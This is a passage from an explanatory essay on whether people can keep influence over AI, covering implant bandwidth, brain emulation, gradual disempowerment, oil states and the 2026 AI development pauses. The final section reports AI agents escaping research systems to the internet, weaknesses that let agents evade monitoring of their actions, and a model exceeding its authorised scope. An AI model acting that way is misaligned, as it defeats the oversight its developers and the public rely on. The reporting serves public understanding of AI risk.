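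A skilled typist can copy 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each new character carries only about one bit of information, so the typist conveys about 10 bits a second. Typists slow down sharply when they copy random letters, which carry more information each.

Zheng and Meister argue that slow fingers are not what limits the rate at which people process information. Their example is a record-holder at solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded, who takes in the information before he moves. A cube has about 43 quintillion arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 yes-or-no questions, or 65 bits. He inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds, which is about 12 bits a second, while hardly using his hands. If hands were the bottleneck, inspecting the cube should have taken far less time than turning its faces, but the two took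 about equally long. People who memorise packs of cards and binary digits for sport reach rates between 5 and 18 bits a second.

Some other measurements are higher. Speech in 17 languages was measured at 39 bits a second and reading at 28 to 45, partly because the speech study made less allowance for how predictable language is. But even a rate of 40 would not help Musk much, since the eyes take in roughly a billion bits a second and computers exchange data at similar rates.

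The typist's formula also converts the speeds of implants into bits. Every bit rate in the table is based on five characters a word and one bit a character, with no allowance for errors. The target of 140 words a minute is Neuralink's goal for its speech trial, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026).

| Way of producing words | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
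| BrainGate typing implant | 22 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink typing, best reported | 40 | 3.3 |
| Stanford speech implant | 62 | 5.2 |
| Skilled typist | 120 | 10 |
| Neuralink's target for speech | 140 | 11.7 |
| Recommended pace for a talk | 160 | 13.3 |

Even if Neuralink met its target, its users would produce words a little more slowly than someone giving a talk. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, and that a telephone would therefore serve him just as well. Results from cursor control fit this prediction so far. Healthy people using a mouse manage 8 to 10 bits a second, and the best Neuralink participants have matched or slightly exceeded that. This is weak support, though, because a person moving a cursor still has to see and choose each target, so the test itself might impose the limit.

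### What the defenders answer

Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the figure of 10 bits a second holds for deliberate thought but leaves out the unconscious control of movement, which occupies most of the nervous system (reported in Xie and Alanwar, 2026, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*). A person walking over rough ground, for example, continually makes fine corrections without consciously choosing them. This is a good reason to expect implants to do more for robotic limbs than for conversation. But the merger argument is about thinking, and Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the case for the figure was "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

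Another possibility is that people think faster than they can act, and that this has gone unnoticed because every measurement relies on behaviour. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, leaves this question open but doubts that the gain would be large. More electrodes give a clearer view of the brain but do not help a person form the next intention any sooner. They also pick up words that the person considered and rejected. Someone has to decide which words count as speech, and if that is the user, the user's slow judgement limits the system again.

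Jiang is equally doubtful about sending skills in the other direction. A pianist's ability depends on her hand size, her muscle strength and years of correcting errors by ear. Copying her brain activity into someone with different hands would not make that person a pianist. Stimulation might speed up practice, and Jiang leaves open whether an implant could add pure knowledge, such as a language's vocabulary.

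Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, accepts the low figure but still defends faster implants. He points out in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that a speed camera needs a sharp picture of a car to read its number plate, even though the plate holds very little information. Similarly, an implant may need thousands of electrodes to recover ten bits. He also argues that people value experience as well as results. A blind person could manage with a spoken description of the Grand Canyon but would rather see it. Both points are good reasons to build better implants for patients, but neither is evidence that the implants would let people think as fast as machines. Angle jokes that if the body isn't what holds people back, their thinking may be the best thing to replace.

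Once implants are fast enough, researchers could test the merger argument by giving the same AI system to implant users and keyboard users, setting both groups the same research or planning tasks, and comparing the results. If the groups did equally well, the faster connection would have given no advantage over a keyboard.

### Who decides in a merged mind

Suppose the connection worked perfectly and the person could veto anything the machine half of the mind did. People read non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, according to Xie and Alanwar, so a 200-word summary of a proposal takes about 50 seconds to read. The person could make about 72 decisions an hour, with no time for reflection. If the machine made only ten choices a second, or 36,000 an hour, the person could review one in 500. The machine would also write the summaries and choose which ones to show.

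A defender of merging with AI can reply that a person could control an AI without reviewing everything it does. The head of a large company directs thousands of people with a few sentences a day. Musk has also compared the merged mind to the brain, in which much of the activity of the cortex, the clever outer layer, serves the simpler and older limbic system. If the limbic system can steer the cortex, perhaps a person could steer an AI.

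The comparison leaves out why the cortex cooperates with the other part of the brain. Both evolved in the same animal and neither can live without the other, whereas an AI could keep running after its human partner died. A chief executive depends on employees who mostly do what she asks, and she can dismiss those who don't. The merged person's control would therefore depend on whether the AI was aligned. Someone at a keyboard could already direct an aligned AI. A faster link would not restrain a misaligned one, and a link that could also write to the brain could let it influence what its partner wanted.

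A mild form of this problem exists today. Implants that turn brain activity into text use language models to guess what the user means, and a high-confidence guess can replace an unusual word with a more common one. The user can still see the mistake and correct it. Angle similarly thinks that people lose their sense of control when an AI mostly steers a robotic limb for them.

Implant users also depend on the manufacturer. Zheng and Meister mention that the main makers of artificial retinas went out of business, leaving patients with abandoned hardware in their eyes. Warwick expected unmodified people to become the lower class, and they might if implants ever made healthy people much more able. But a company that controlled the software in its customers' heads would have power over them that it didn't have over anyone else. Implant users could then dominate their neighbours, in Pettit's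 sense of the word, and still be dominated by the company.

### Copying a brain

A brain emulation would avoid the limit on thinking speed because a faster computer could speed up the whole brain, not just its connection to the outside world. A mind that handled 10 bits a second would handle 10,000 if it ran a thousand times faster. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, both then at Oxford, set out the steps toward emulating a brain in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008).

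1. **Scan.** Preserve a brain, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick, and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. (A human hair is about 80,000 nanometres wide.)
2. **Interpret.** Trace each neuron from slice to slice, find its connections, called synapses, and work out how each one behaves.
3. **Simulate.** Run the resulting model on a computer and connect it to a body, either a robot or a virtual one.

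Simulating a brain is attractive because it would not require understanding how the brain produces intelligence, only knowing how each kind of part works and copying the parts accurately. The scan destroys the brain, so a simulation could help a living person keep up with machines only if the copy counted as that person.

Researchers have mapped the wiring of whole fly brains and part of a mouse's brain. In October 2024, Dorkenwald and colleagues published a map of an adult female fruit fly's brain in Nature, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. In April 2025, a consortium called MICrONS published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, which contains about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. The team had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos. In October 2025, another group released a map of a male fly's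 brain and nerve cord, the fly's version of a spinal cord, with about 166,000 neurons in total.

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as the female fly's, and a volume of roughly 1.2 million cubic millimetres. The microscopes took about six months to photograph the cubic-millimetre mouse sample and produced 1.6 petabytes of images. At that pace, a human brain would take 600,000 years, and the images would fill about two billion one-terabyte drives. Software traced the fly's neurons, but people spent about 33 years of combined working time correcting the results. Correcting a human brain map at the same rate per neuron would take some 20 million years. Better software is reducing the need for correction, and newer methods that swell the tissue in a gel let researchers trace neurons with ordinary light microscopes, but they would have to improve by a factor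 of many thousands to map a human brain.

Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a fairly simple simulation of a human brain would take about 10¹⁸ calculations a second, which the American supercomputer Frontier reached in 2022. But if the simulation had to include the chemistry inside each cell, they estimated it would need about 10²⁵, ten million times as many.

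### What a wiring map leaves out

A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but gives only a rough indication of how strongly. It also omits how readily each neuron fires, how its connections change with learning, and which chemicals were present in the tissue at the time. These factors can change what a circuit does even when the same neurons stay connected.

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published their wiring in 1986, yet nobody has built a simulation that reproduces everything the worm does. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi et al., 2023) reports how the worm's other neurons responded when individual neurons were switched on one at a time. The responses differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because neurons also signal with chemicals that travel outside the synapses.

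Results from the fly are more encouraging. Shiu and colleagues (2024) simulated most of its brain using only the wiring map and a prediction of whether each neuron excites or inhibits its neighbours, treating the neurons as otherwise identical. When they activated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted which other neurons would respond and which would move the mouthparts to feed. A rough copy may be enough to reproduce a reflex. A useful copy of a person would also need that person's memories and skills, which probably depend on the strengths of connections that the map shows only roughly.

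### Hanson's age of em

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, asks in *The Age of Em* (2016) what would happen if brain emulation worked and became cheap. He calls an emulated person an "em". Once someone had scanned one good lawyer, a firm could run a thousand copies of her the same afternoon.

Suppose the hardware and electricity for an em cost $1 an hour, and employers pay human lawyers $30. Anyone who owns a copy can undercut the humans and still make a large profit, so owners will keep making copies until competition drives the wage down to about $1. That wage covers all an em needs, but not a human's rent. Hanson expects nearly all ems to be copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people, and the economy to double every month or so.

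He thinks ordinary humans would lose their jobs in such an economy, but those with investments could live well off them. In his scenario, a typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a human, so one day for a human would be almost three years for the em. If a human parliament debated a law for a month, the em society it was regulating would live through more than eighty years. Humans could hardly take part in that society's decisions, and would be subordinate even if they were rich.

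Hanson compares humans living among ems (simulated brains) to pensioners, whom workers rarely rob, though they easily could, because the same laws protect everybody's property. But workers also have reason to protect pensioners because pensioners vote and because workers expect to grow old and need the same protection. Ems would have neither reason to protect humans. The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague, argues instead that buyers would choose the most obedient people to copy, so ems would be closer to slaves than rulers. Their human owners might keep power over both the ems and everyone else.

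The main objection to the scenario is that other kinds of AI will match people before brain emulations do. Hanson guessed that emulation might arrive within about a century and that software written without copying a brain would take much longer to match people. Since then, language models have gone from barely being able to write a paragraph to doing a growing share of AI research, while the largest complete map of an adult brain is still a fly's. The wage argument still holds if other AI comes first, because it applies to any worker that a company can copy for less than a human wage. But the character of the workers would change, since ems would begin with human memories and affections and an AI system might not.

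AI could also speed up brain emulation by tracing neurons and designing better microscopes. But if only a superintelligence can complete the work, the first emulated people will initially be less capable than the AI that created them.

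## Gradual disempowerment: losing influence without a takeover

Hanson's ems would push people out of the economy by working for less. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary AI systems could do this too, and that people would lose their influence over governments and culture along with their jobs. This could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked. The paper makes six claims.

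1. People live within large systems, mainly economies, states and cultures, that broadly give them what they want. Nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems on course in two ways. They do it deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and they do it without trying, because the systems need their labour and thought.
3. If AI supplies the labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
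4. These systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI would pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so one that drifts away from what people want can pull the others with it.
6. If they all drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may be unable to meet their basic needs.

Most of the argument depends on the second claim. Kulveit and colleagues say that the influence people have simply by being needed is easy to overlook, because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it. The claim is hard to test for the same reason.

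### Why institutions need people

In the United States, pay for work equals about 60 percent of economic output, and consumer spending about 70 percent. Kulveit and colleagues take these figures as a sign that the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. You can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want your money, and you have money mainly because somebody finds your work useful. If AI did the work, most people's wages would stop, and they would have much less say over what the economy produced. They could keep spending, however, if they had another source of income, as pensioners and shareholders do now.

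Companies would have good reasons to replace people even if nobody wanted humans to lose influence. A firm whose managers check every decision is slower than a rival that skips the checks. Employers also have to pay payroll taxes and minimum wages for people but not for software. Once people expect machines to take over a skill, fewer of them learn it and fewer employers teach it, which gives other employers another reason to buy the machines.

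States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Rulers who wanted productive workers and willing soldiers often had to build schools and grant political rights. The United States, for example, lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, when it was drafting 18-year-old men to fight in Vietnam. Governments also depend on people to carry out their orders. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. An automated force would refuse such an order only if somebody had built it to. AI surveillance might also let a government stop a protest before it started.

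Culture depends on people because ideas have needed human minds to spread. Beliefs that ruined the communities holding them tended to die out with those communities, which limited how harmful a lasting belief could be. AI systems can now write, recommend and summarise, so ideas could in principle spread among machines regardless of their effect on people. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

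This is the most speculative part of the argument. Sydney did little harm, and it spread because people found it funny or alarming, so it doesn't show that culture can function without human involvement.

### A household living on transfers

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems may not correct one another, because influence can run in any direction. Governments regulate companies and voters can replace governments, but tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape both the law and public attitudes to smoking. Using a healthy system to repair another can also weaken the healthy one.

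Suppose a couple earn $80,000 a year and pay $15,000 of it in tax. AI takes over both their jobs, and the government taxes AI companies and pays the couple $100,000 a year. They have more to spend than before, but they can no longer threaten to strike. The government used to lose $15,000 a year in tax if they fell ill or emigrated, whereas now it would save $100,000 a year if they left. The payment solves their economic problem by making them depend entirely on the government's goodwill, just when the government has less reason to care about them.

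Other remedies have similar drawbacks. A government could protect people from manipulative AI content, but it would then have more control over what they read. Voters could make more decisions directly, but then anyone who could manipulate public opinion would have more power over the state.

If every household's spending rose in the same proportion as the couple's while the economy grew tenfold, consumers' share of output would fall from 70 percent to about 11 percent. The rest might go to computing centres and factories that AI-run firms ordered from one another. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, because people live well but have little influence over what happens. They compare it to many Indigenous cultures in North America. Artists in these cultures have better tools and larger audiences than ever, but the cultures remain marginal in the countries around them.

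Absolute disempowerment means that people can no longer secure basic needs. Suppose the couple's food, rent and electricity cost $40,000 a year. AI companies also want land and energy, and if they bid up the cost of these necessities to $120,000, the couple could not live on their $100,000, even though the economy was richer than ever. The government could prevent this by raising the payment, which it should be able to afford in an economy ten times as large. Absolute disempowerment therefore also requires a government that does not want to help or can no longer tax the companies. Relative disempowerment requires neither, so it is much more likely. It would still be subordination in Pettit's sense, since the couple would live comfortably by somebody else's permission.

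### States that live on oil

Binder, whose calculations suggest that an automated economy could double about every year, says that "full automation could make every state a petrostate." No government has yet replaced its workers with machines, but several, which political scientists call rentier states, have lived mainly on oil money instead of taxes. If governments listen to people because they need their taxes, rentier states should listen less.

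*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) was the first careful statistical test of this idea. Specialists on the Middle East had long blamed oil for the region's lack of democracy, but they could not isolate oil's effect by studying that region alone, because nearly all its governments had been authoritarian since independence and its countries also shared a religion and much of their colonial history. Ross therefore used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and controlled for other influences, including income and Islam. He found that oil wealth tended to make states less democratic, both in the Middle East and elsewhere, and that other minerals had a similar effect.

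Ross also tested three explanations and found at least limited support for each. The first is that governments with oil can keep taxes low and spend freely on patronage, which reduces the demand for accountability. The second is that they can afford larger security forces. The third is that oil wealth may not bring the social changes, such as more education and more specialised work, that usually promote democracy. The first explanation is the closest to Kulveit and colleagues' argument, and case studies give it some support. After the discovery of oil, the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar became less accountable to the merchants, and when Jordan's foreign aid fell in the 1980s, its people pressed harder for representation. But John Waterbury, another specialist on the region, objected that heavy taxes there had led to revolts but rarely to demands for democracy.

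Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the whole finding in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Kuwait and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil, so what looks like an effect of oil in a comparison between countries may have another cause. Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over time, using records that in some cases go back to the nineteenth century, to see whether it became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. They found no such tendency in the long run, and if anything a slight one in the opposite direction. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, likewise found no robust long-run effect of oil income on three measures of democracy and civil liberties. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* describes research by Thad Dunning which found that oil-rich countries in Latin America have on average been more democratic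 than their neighbours.

Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that long records hide a change in the 1970s. Until then foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil, and rulers had the money to do without taxpayers only after governments nationalised the industry. This is a good answer because it fits the proposed mechanism, but it leaves a much shorter period in which to test that mechanism. In a 2013 review of the research, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross makes the narrower claim that there is robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable.

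The narrower claim is easier to believe. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and it remained one of the most democratic countries in the world even though it earned more than 13 percent of its national income from fuel exports in 1995. The evidence from oil therefore suggests that AI wealth would help existing dictators stay in power, but it gives little reason to expect an established democracy to decay.

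Oil is a mild test, however, because Norway still taxes wages and every oil state needs human soldiers and police officers. Full automation would remove those needs too, and there is no historical precedent for what would follow. Kuwait's citizens live well but have limited power over their government, which is close to the relative form of disempowerment.

### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in these scenarios society slides towards disaster while hardly anyone fights back. Kulveit and colleagues describe many feedback loops, all of which make matters worse. Real societies also have negative feedback, in which a harm provokes a reaction that limits it. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. The people AI threatens are often skilled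 professionals, who may organise better than the Luddites did.

He also expects people to be divided. Those whose livelihoods depend on AI companies might defend the technology against those who have lost their work or independence to it. Some people will grow attached to AI companions, while others will resent being managed by a machine. Europe, China and the United States are also unlikely to lose control in the same way or at the same time, because their laws and institutions differ so much.

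Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectation of very advanced AI changes society enough to change how the technology develops. A prediction of disempowerment could then help prevent it. The calls in 2026 to slow down AI show that expectations can have political effects before the predicted machines exist.

He is right that there is too little about conflict in the scenario. But Kulveit and colleagues allow that people may notice what is happening. They argue that resistance will be difficult because companies can use their growing wealth to influence law and opinion, and because an automated police force could suppress unrest. The example of the Luddites does not refute this, because they lost after the government sent thousands of soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death.

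A more encouraging case is the 2023 strike by Hollywood screenwriters, which lasted nearly five months and won limits on studios' use of AI. The strike worked because the studios still needed writers. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, while people still have work to withhold, but the harm is also least obvious then. If people wait to react until most of them have lost their jobs, they may have little left to bargain with.

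Jedlička concedes that revolts can fail and leave the existing order stronger. He also thinks the gradual scenario could unfold for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted it. His argument gives good reason to expect a more violent and uneven course than the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, but he does not estimate how often resistance would succeed.

### Accumulating harms

Jedlička makes the same criticism of a scenario that ends in collapse. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" risks, in which a very powerful AI causes a catastrophe in a single event, with "accumulative" risks, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a modest shock makes it collapse, much as a small trading error can set off a chain of automated sales in a financial market.

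In her fictional example, set in 2040, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids, and small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier germs. Surveillance has spread in democracies as well as dictatorships, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each harm makes the others harder to repair. For instance, a country that cannot agree on basic facts will struggle to agree on what to do about unemployment.

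Such a collapse would be a disaster, but it need not leave people subordinate to anyone. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, the power stations keep running and the economy grows, but people lose their say in how it works. The harms Kasirzadeh describes matter here mainly because they would leave a society less able to prevent that loss of influence. Her scenario also depends on governments leaving many separate problems unsolved for years. They have done so with climate change, but banks and electricity companies usually repair their systems after an attack.

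### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that people will hand over control. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, whose wide effects took decades to appear. It distinguishes between inventing a method, developing useful products, and the slow process in which organisations change how they work. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. Large gains came about forty years after the first power stations, once owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

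They expect AI to spread slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, because regulators and customers will demand proof that it works. They also expect people to keep control, because a badly controlled system makes too many errors to be good for business. Much human work would then be telling AI systems what to do and checking the results.

Slow adoption would give people time to respond, but it does not rule out gradual disempowerment, which is slow by definition. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about control is more directly relevant, and it holds best where errors are visible and lose the company money. A bank will soon notice if its software makes bad loans, but it does not have the same reason to intervene if the software makes profitable decisions that are bad for customers or the public. Checking also takes time and skill. People at Anthropic already cannot review code as fast as Claude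 writes it, and doctors may become worse at reading images after relying on software.

Binder expects AI that can do whole jobs to spread more like skilled workers entering the economy than like cars or trains. He points out that generative AI has already spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. He also argues that a few years' delay matters little when the arrival date of such AI is uncertain by decades. He may be right about AI that can do everything a good employee does. Until it exists, companies have to rearrange their work around systems that can do only some tasks, and Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that this will take a long time.

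### Ownership and votes

People who lose their jobs might still keep their property, and if citizens held shares in the AI companies, a growing economy would make them richer without any work. But Beren Millidge, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, argues that owning capital does not preserve power when technology changes quickly. England's landowners were very well placed at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to factory owners.

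The landowners are a fair example of relative disempowerment. Many of them stayed rich for generations, and the change took most of a century. But other humans replaced them at the top, and this new elite still needed workers and eventually had to share power with them. Most households today also start from a much weaker position than an English duke did, because they own few shares or none.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to distribute power as well as money, because a later government could stop the payments. They suggest giving each citizen a digital key to a portion of the country's computing power, which only that citizen could switch on or lease to someone else. People could then withhold computing power as workers now withhold labour.

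This would restore some of the couple's bargaining power, but one person's share would be far too small to matter, so people would still have to organise. A government could also build new computers that nobody held a key to. The proposal would work only if the keys covered most of the computing power the economy needed and nobody could override them.

Votes are harder to dilute than shares, as long as only people can vote. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against giving the vote to AI agents, which could quickly outnumber people. A human electorate could vote to tax AI companies heavily or to reserve certain decisions for people.

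A vote has an effect only if somebody carries out the result. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Officials might then need more AI to check the answers. Elections would continue, but voters would be choosing between politicians who understood little of what their government was doing. This could happen without any change in the law. But ministers have always relied on civil servants who know more than they do, and elected governments have still managed to change direction. The arrangement fails only when ministers have nobody to turn to who can judge the advice independently.

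### What the employment figures show

So far, AI has not replaced human labour on anywhere near the scale the scenario requires. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that they found no widespread displacement of workers. But in the jobs most exposed to AI, they found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19 percent below that of their peers. Companies may be using AI for tasks they once gave to beginners, although a general slowdown in hiring in those industries could have a similar effect. If AI is the cause, fewer experienced people will be available to check its work in ten years.

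Workers' share of American output is also a poor indicator at present. Kulveit and colleagues describe it as remarkably stable at around 60 percent for more than a century. The Bureau of Labor Statistics measures it differently, and its figure for private business fell by several percentage points between 2000 and the early 2010s, before large language models existed. Economists have blamed that fall on globalisation, the growing power of large firms and earlier kinds of automation. A further fall in the next few years would therefore not prove that AI was responsible.

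Firms are adopting AI steadily but not explosively. The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they used it rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to figures reported in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. At that pace, it would take nearly five more years to reach half. Large companies are moving faster. In a survey published the same month, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on profits had stayed at 37 percent.

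More activity does not always mean more useful output. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180 percent but raised software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads.

These figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account better than they fit rapid replacement, but they cannot rule out Kulveit and colleagues' scenario. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate one model in which wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, because people become more productive at the remaining tasks, and then collapse shortly before automation is complete. High employment and rising pay in the early years would therefore be consistent with both that outcome and one in which people keep their jobs permanently.

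Job statistics are also a poor measure of who makes the decisions. A company could employ as many people as before while its managers approved whatever the software recommended. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring influence more directly, for example by tracking the number of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems and the amount of money those systems spend without supervision. If both rose for years, people would be losing influence even if employment held steady.

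## The pauses and accords of 2026: can people stop or slow the process?

People who saw that they were losing influence could still refuse to build the next generation of machines, as long as they controlled the data centres. The fifth condition is that they cannot or will not do so. Until the summer of 2026 this was mostly theoretical. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have both halted some of their most important work for safety reasons, though never for long.

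### Why competitors race

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. Each pair of numbers in the table shows what A gets, then what B gets.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The players could also be two countries.

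The numbers do not include the danger of racing. Suppose each company that races adds a 10 percent chance of a disaster that would lower each company's payoff by 20. Each racer then lowers both payoffs by 2 on average. If B slows, A gets 2 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets minus 3 by racing and minus 2 by slowing. Slowing is now the better choice in both cases, so the companies do not need an agreement. But if they estimate the added chance at 4 percent, the expected loss is only 0.8, less than the one point that racing gains, and they race again. A company also counts only its own losses, so harm to everyone else enters the calculation only if a court or regulator makes the company pay for it.

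Slowing down is also easier to sustain when the two sides face the same choice repeatedly. A could slow for as long as B does, then race in every round after B first races. By racing first, B would gain one point in that round but lose two in every later one. That is worthwhile only if the chance of another round is below one in three. But a company that expected recursive self-improvement to give it an unbeatable lead would not expect many more rounds.

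A truce also requires each side to see what the other is doing. If B could race unnoticed for ten rounds, it would gain ten points before it lost any. A large data centre is hard to hide, but nobody can tell from outside whether its chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

### What the companies stopped

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its safety policy's pledge to pause development, whatever its rivals did, if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is largely what the table predicts. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published in July, provided the slogan for a slowdown but was not binding on anyone.

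The halts began after the attack on Hugging Face that month.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reward-based training of its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned run of such training | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | Training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks |
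| Anthropic, from November | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | The first 14 days |

Each company chose these halts and could end them when it liked. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI also moved resources towards safety in August. The September pause came after a configuration error allowed the escape that California cites in its lawsuit. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. Some of them reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

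OpenAI fixed these flaws, resumed training on 1 October and announced the restart on 23 October. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research had described other weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to avoid monitoring of hundreds of their actions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the patches. The pause was useful, but 11 days was probably too short to find every flaw.

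OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters.

### A speed limit of 14 days

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the fullest case for going slower. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he changed his mind because AI has begun to speed up AI research, and because a more capable swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Now, he argues, even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

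Anthropic's chief executive proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on standards and limits, and finally their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. The evaluators would provide the verification that an agreement to slow down needs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should slow down and promised to give evaluators access too. Musk also endorsed the plan, but said that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold the results from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*).

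Six METR researchers have worked inside Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. The blogger Zvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has given its evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. Competition therefore hinders the evaluations, which were meant to restrain it.

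On 30 November, Amodei announced the two Anthropic measures in the table. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he called the six-week delay "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Its commercial cost may be very substantial, but it would take nearly nine such delays to provide one extra year.

The 14-day wait drew more scorn. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) now thinks 85 would have been fairer. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might come between the start of full recursive self-improvement and a dangerous level of ability, in which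 case the 14-day waits would total 84 days. The true delay would be shorter, because Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

Amodei describes the 14 days as an experiment and wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. Over six generations, that would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two he asked for in September. The competition argument would lead us to expect the gap between the 14 days and the longer wait, because a company acting alone will accept only a small part of the delay it would accept if its rivals had to wait too.

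Investors did not seem alarmed. Shares in Anthropic, which had gone public in November, rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Investors may have thought the delay would cost little, or expected the proposed law to hold back Anthropic's competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already pointed out that the company asking everyone to slow down was the one winning the race. That is a reason not to let Anthropic write the rules, but the danger is still real.

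Neither company stopped releasing powerful models. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, before the essay appeared. Freedom Bunker reports that Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, and that Anthropic has now paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

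### What governments agreed

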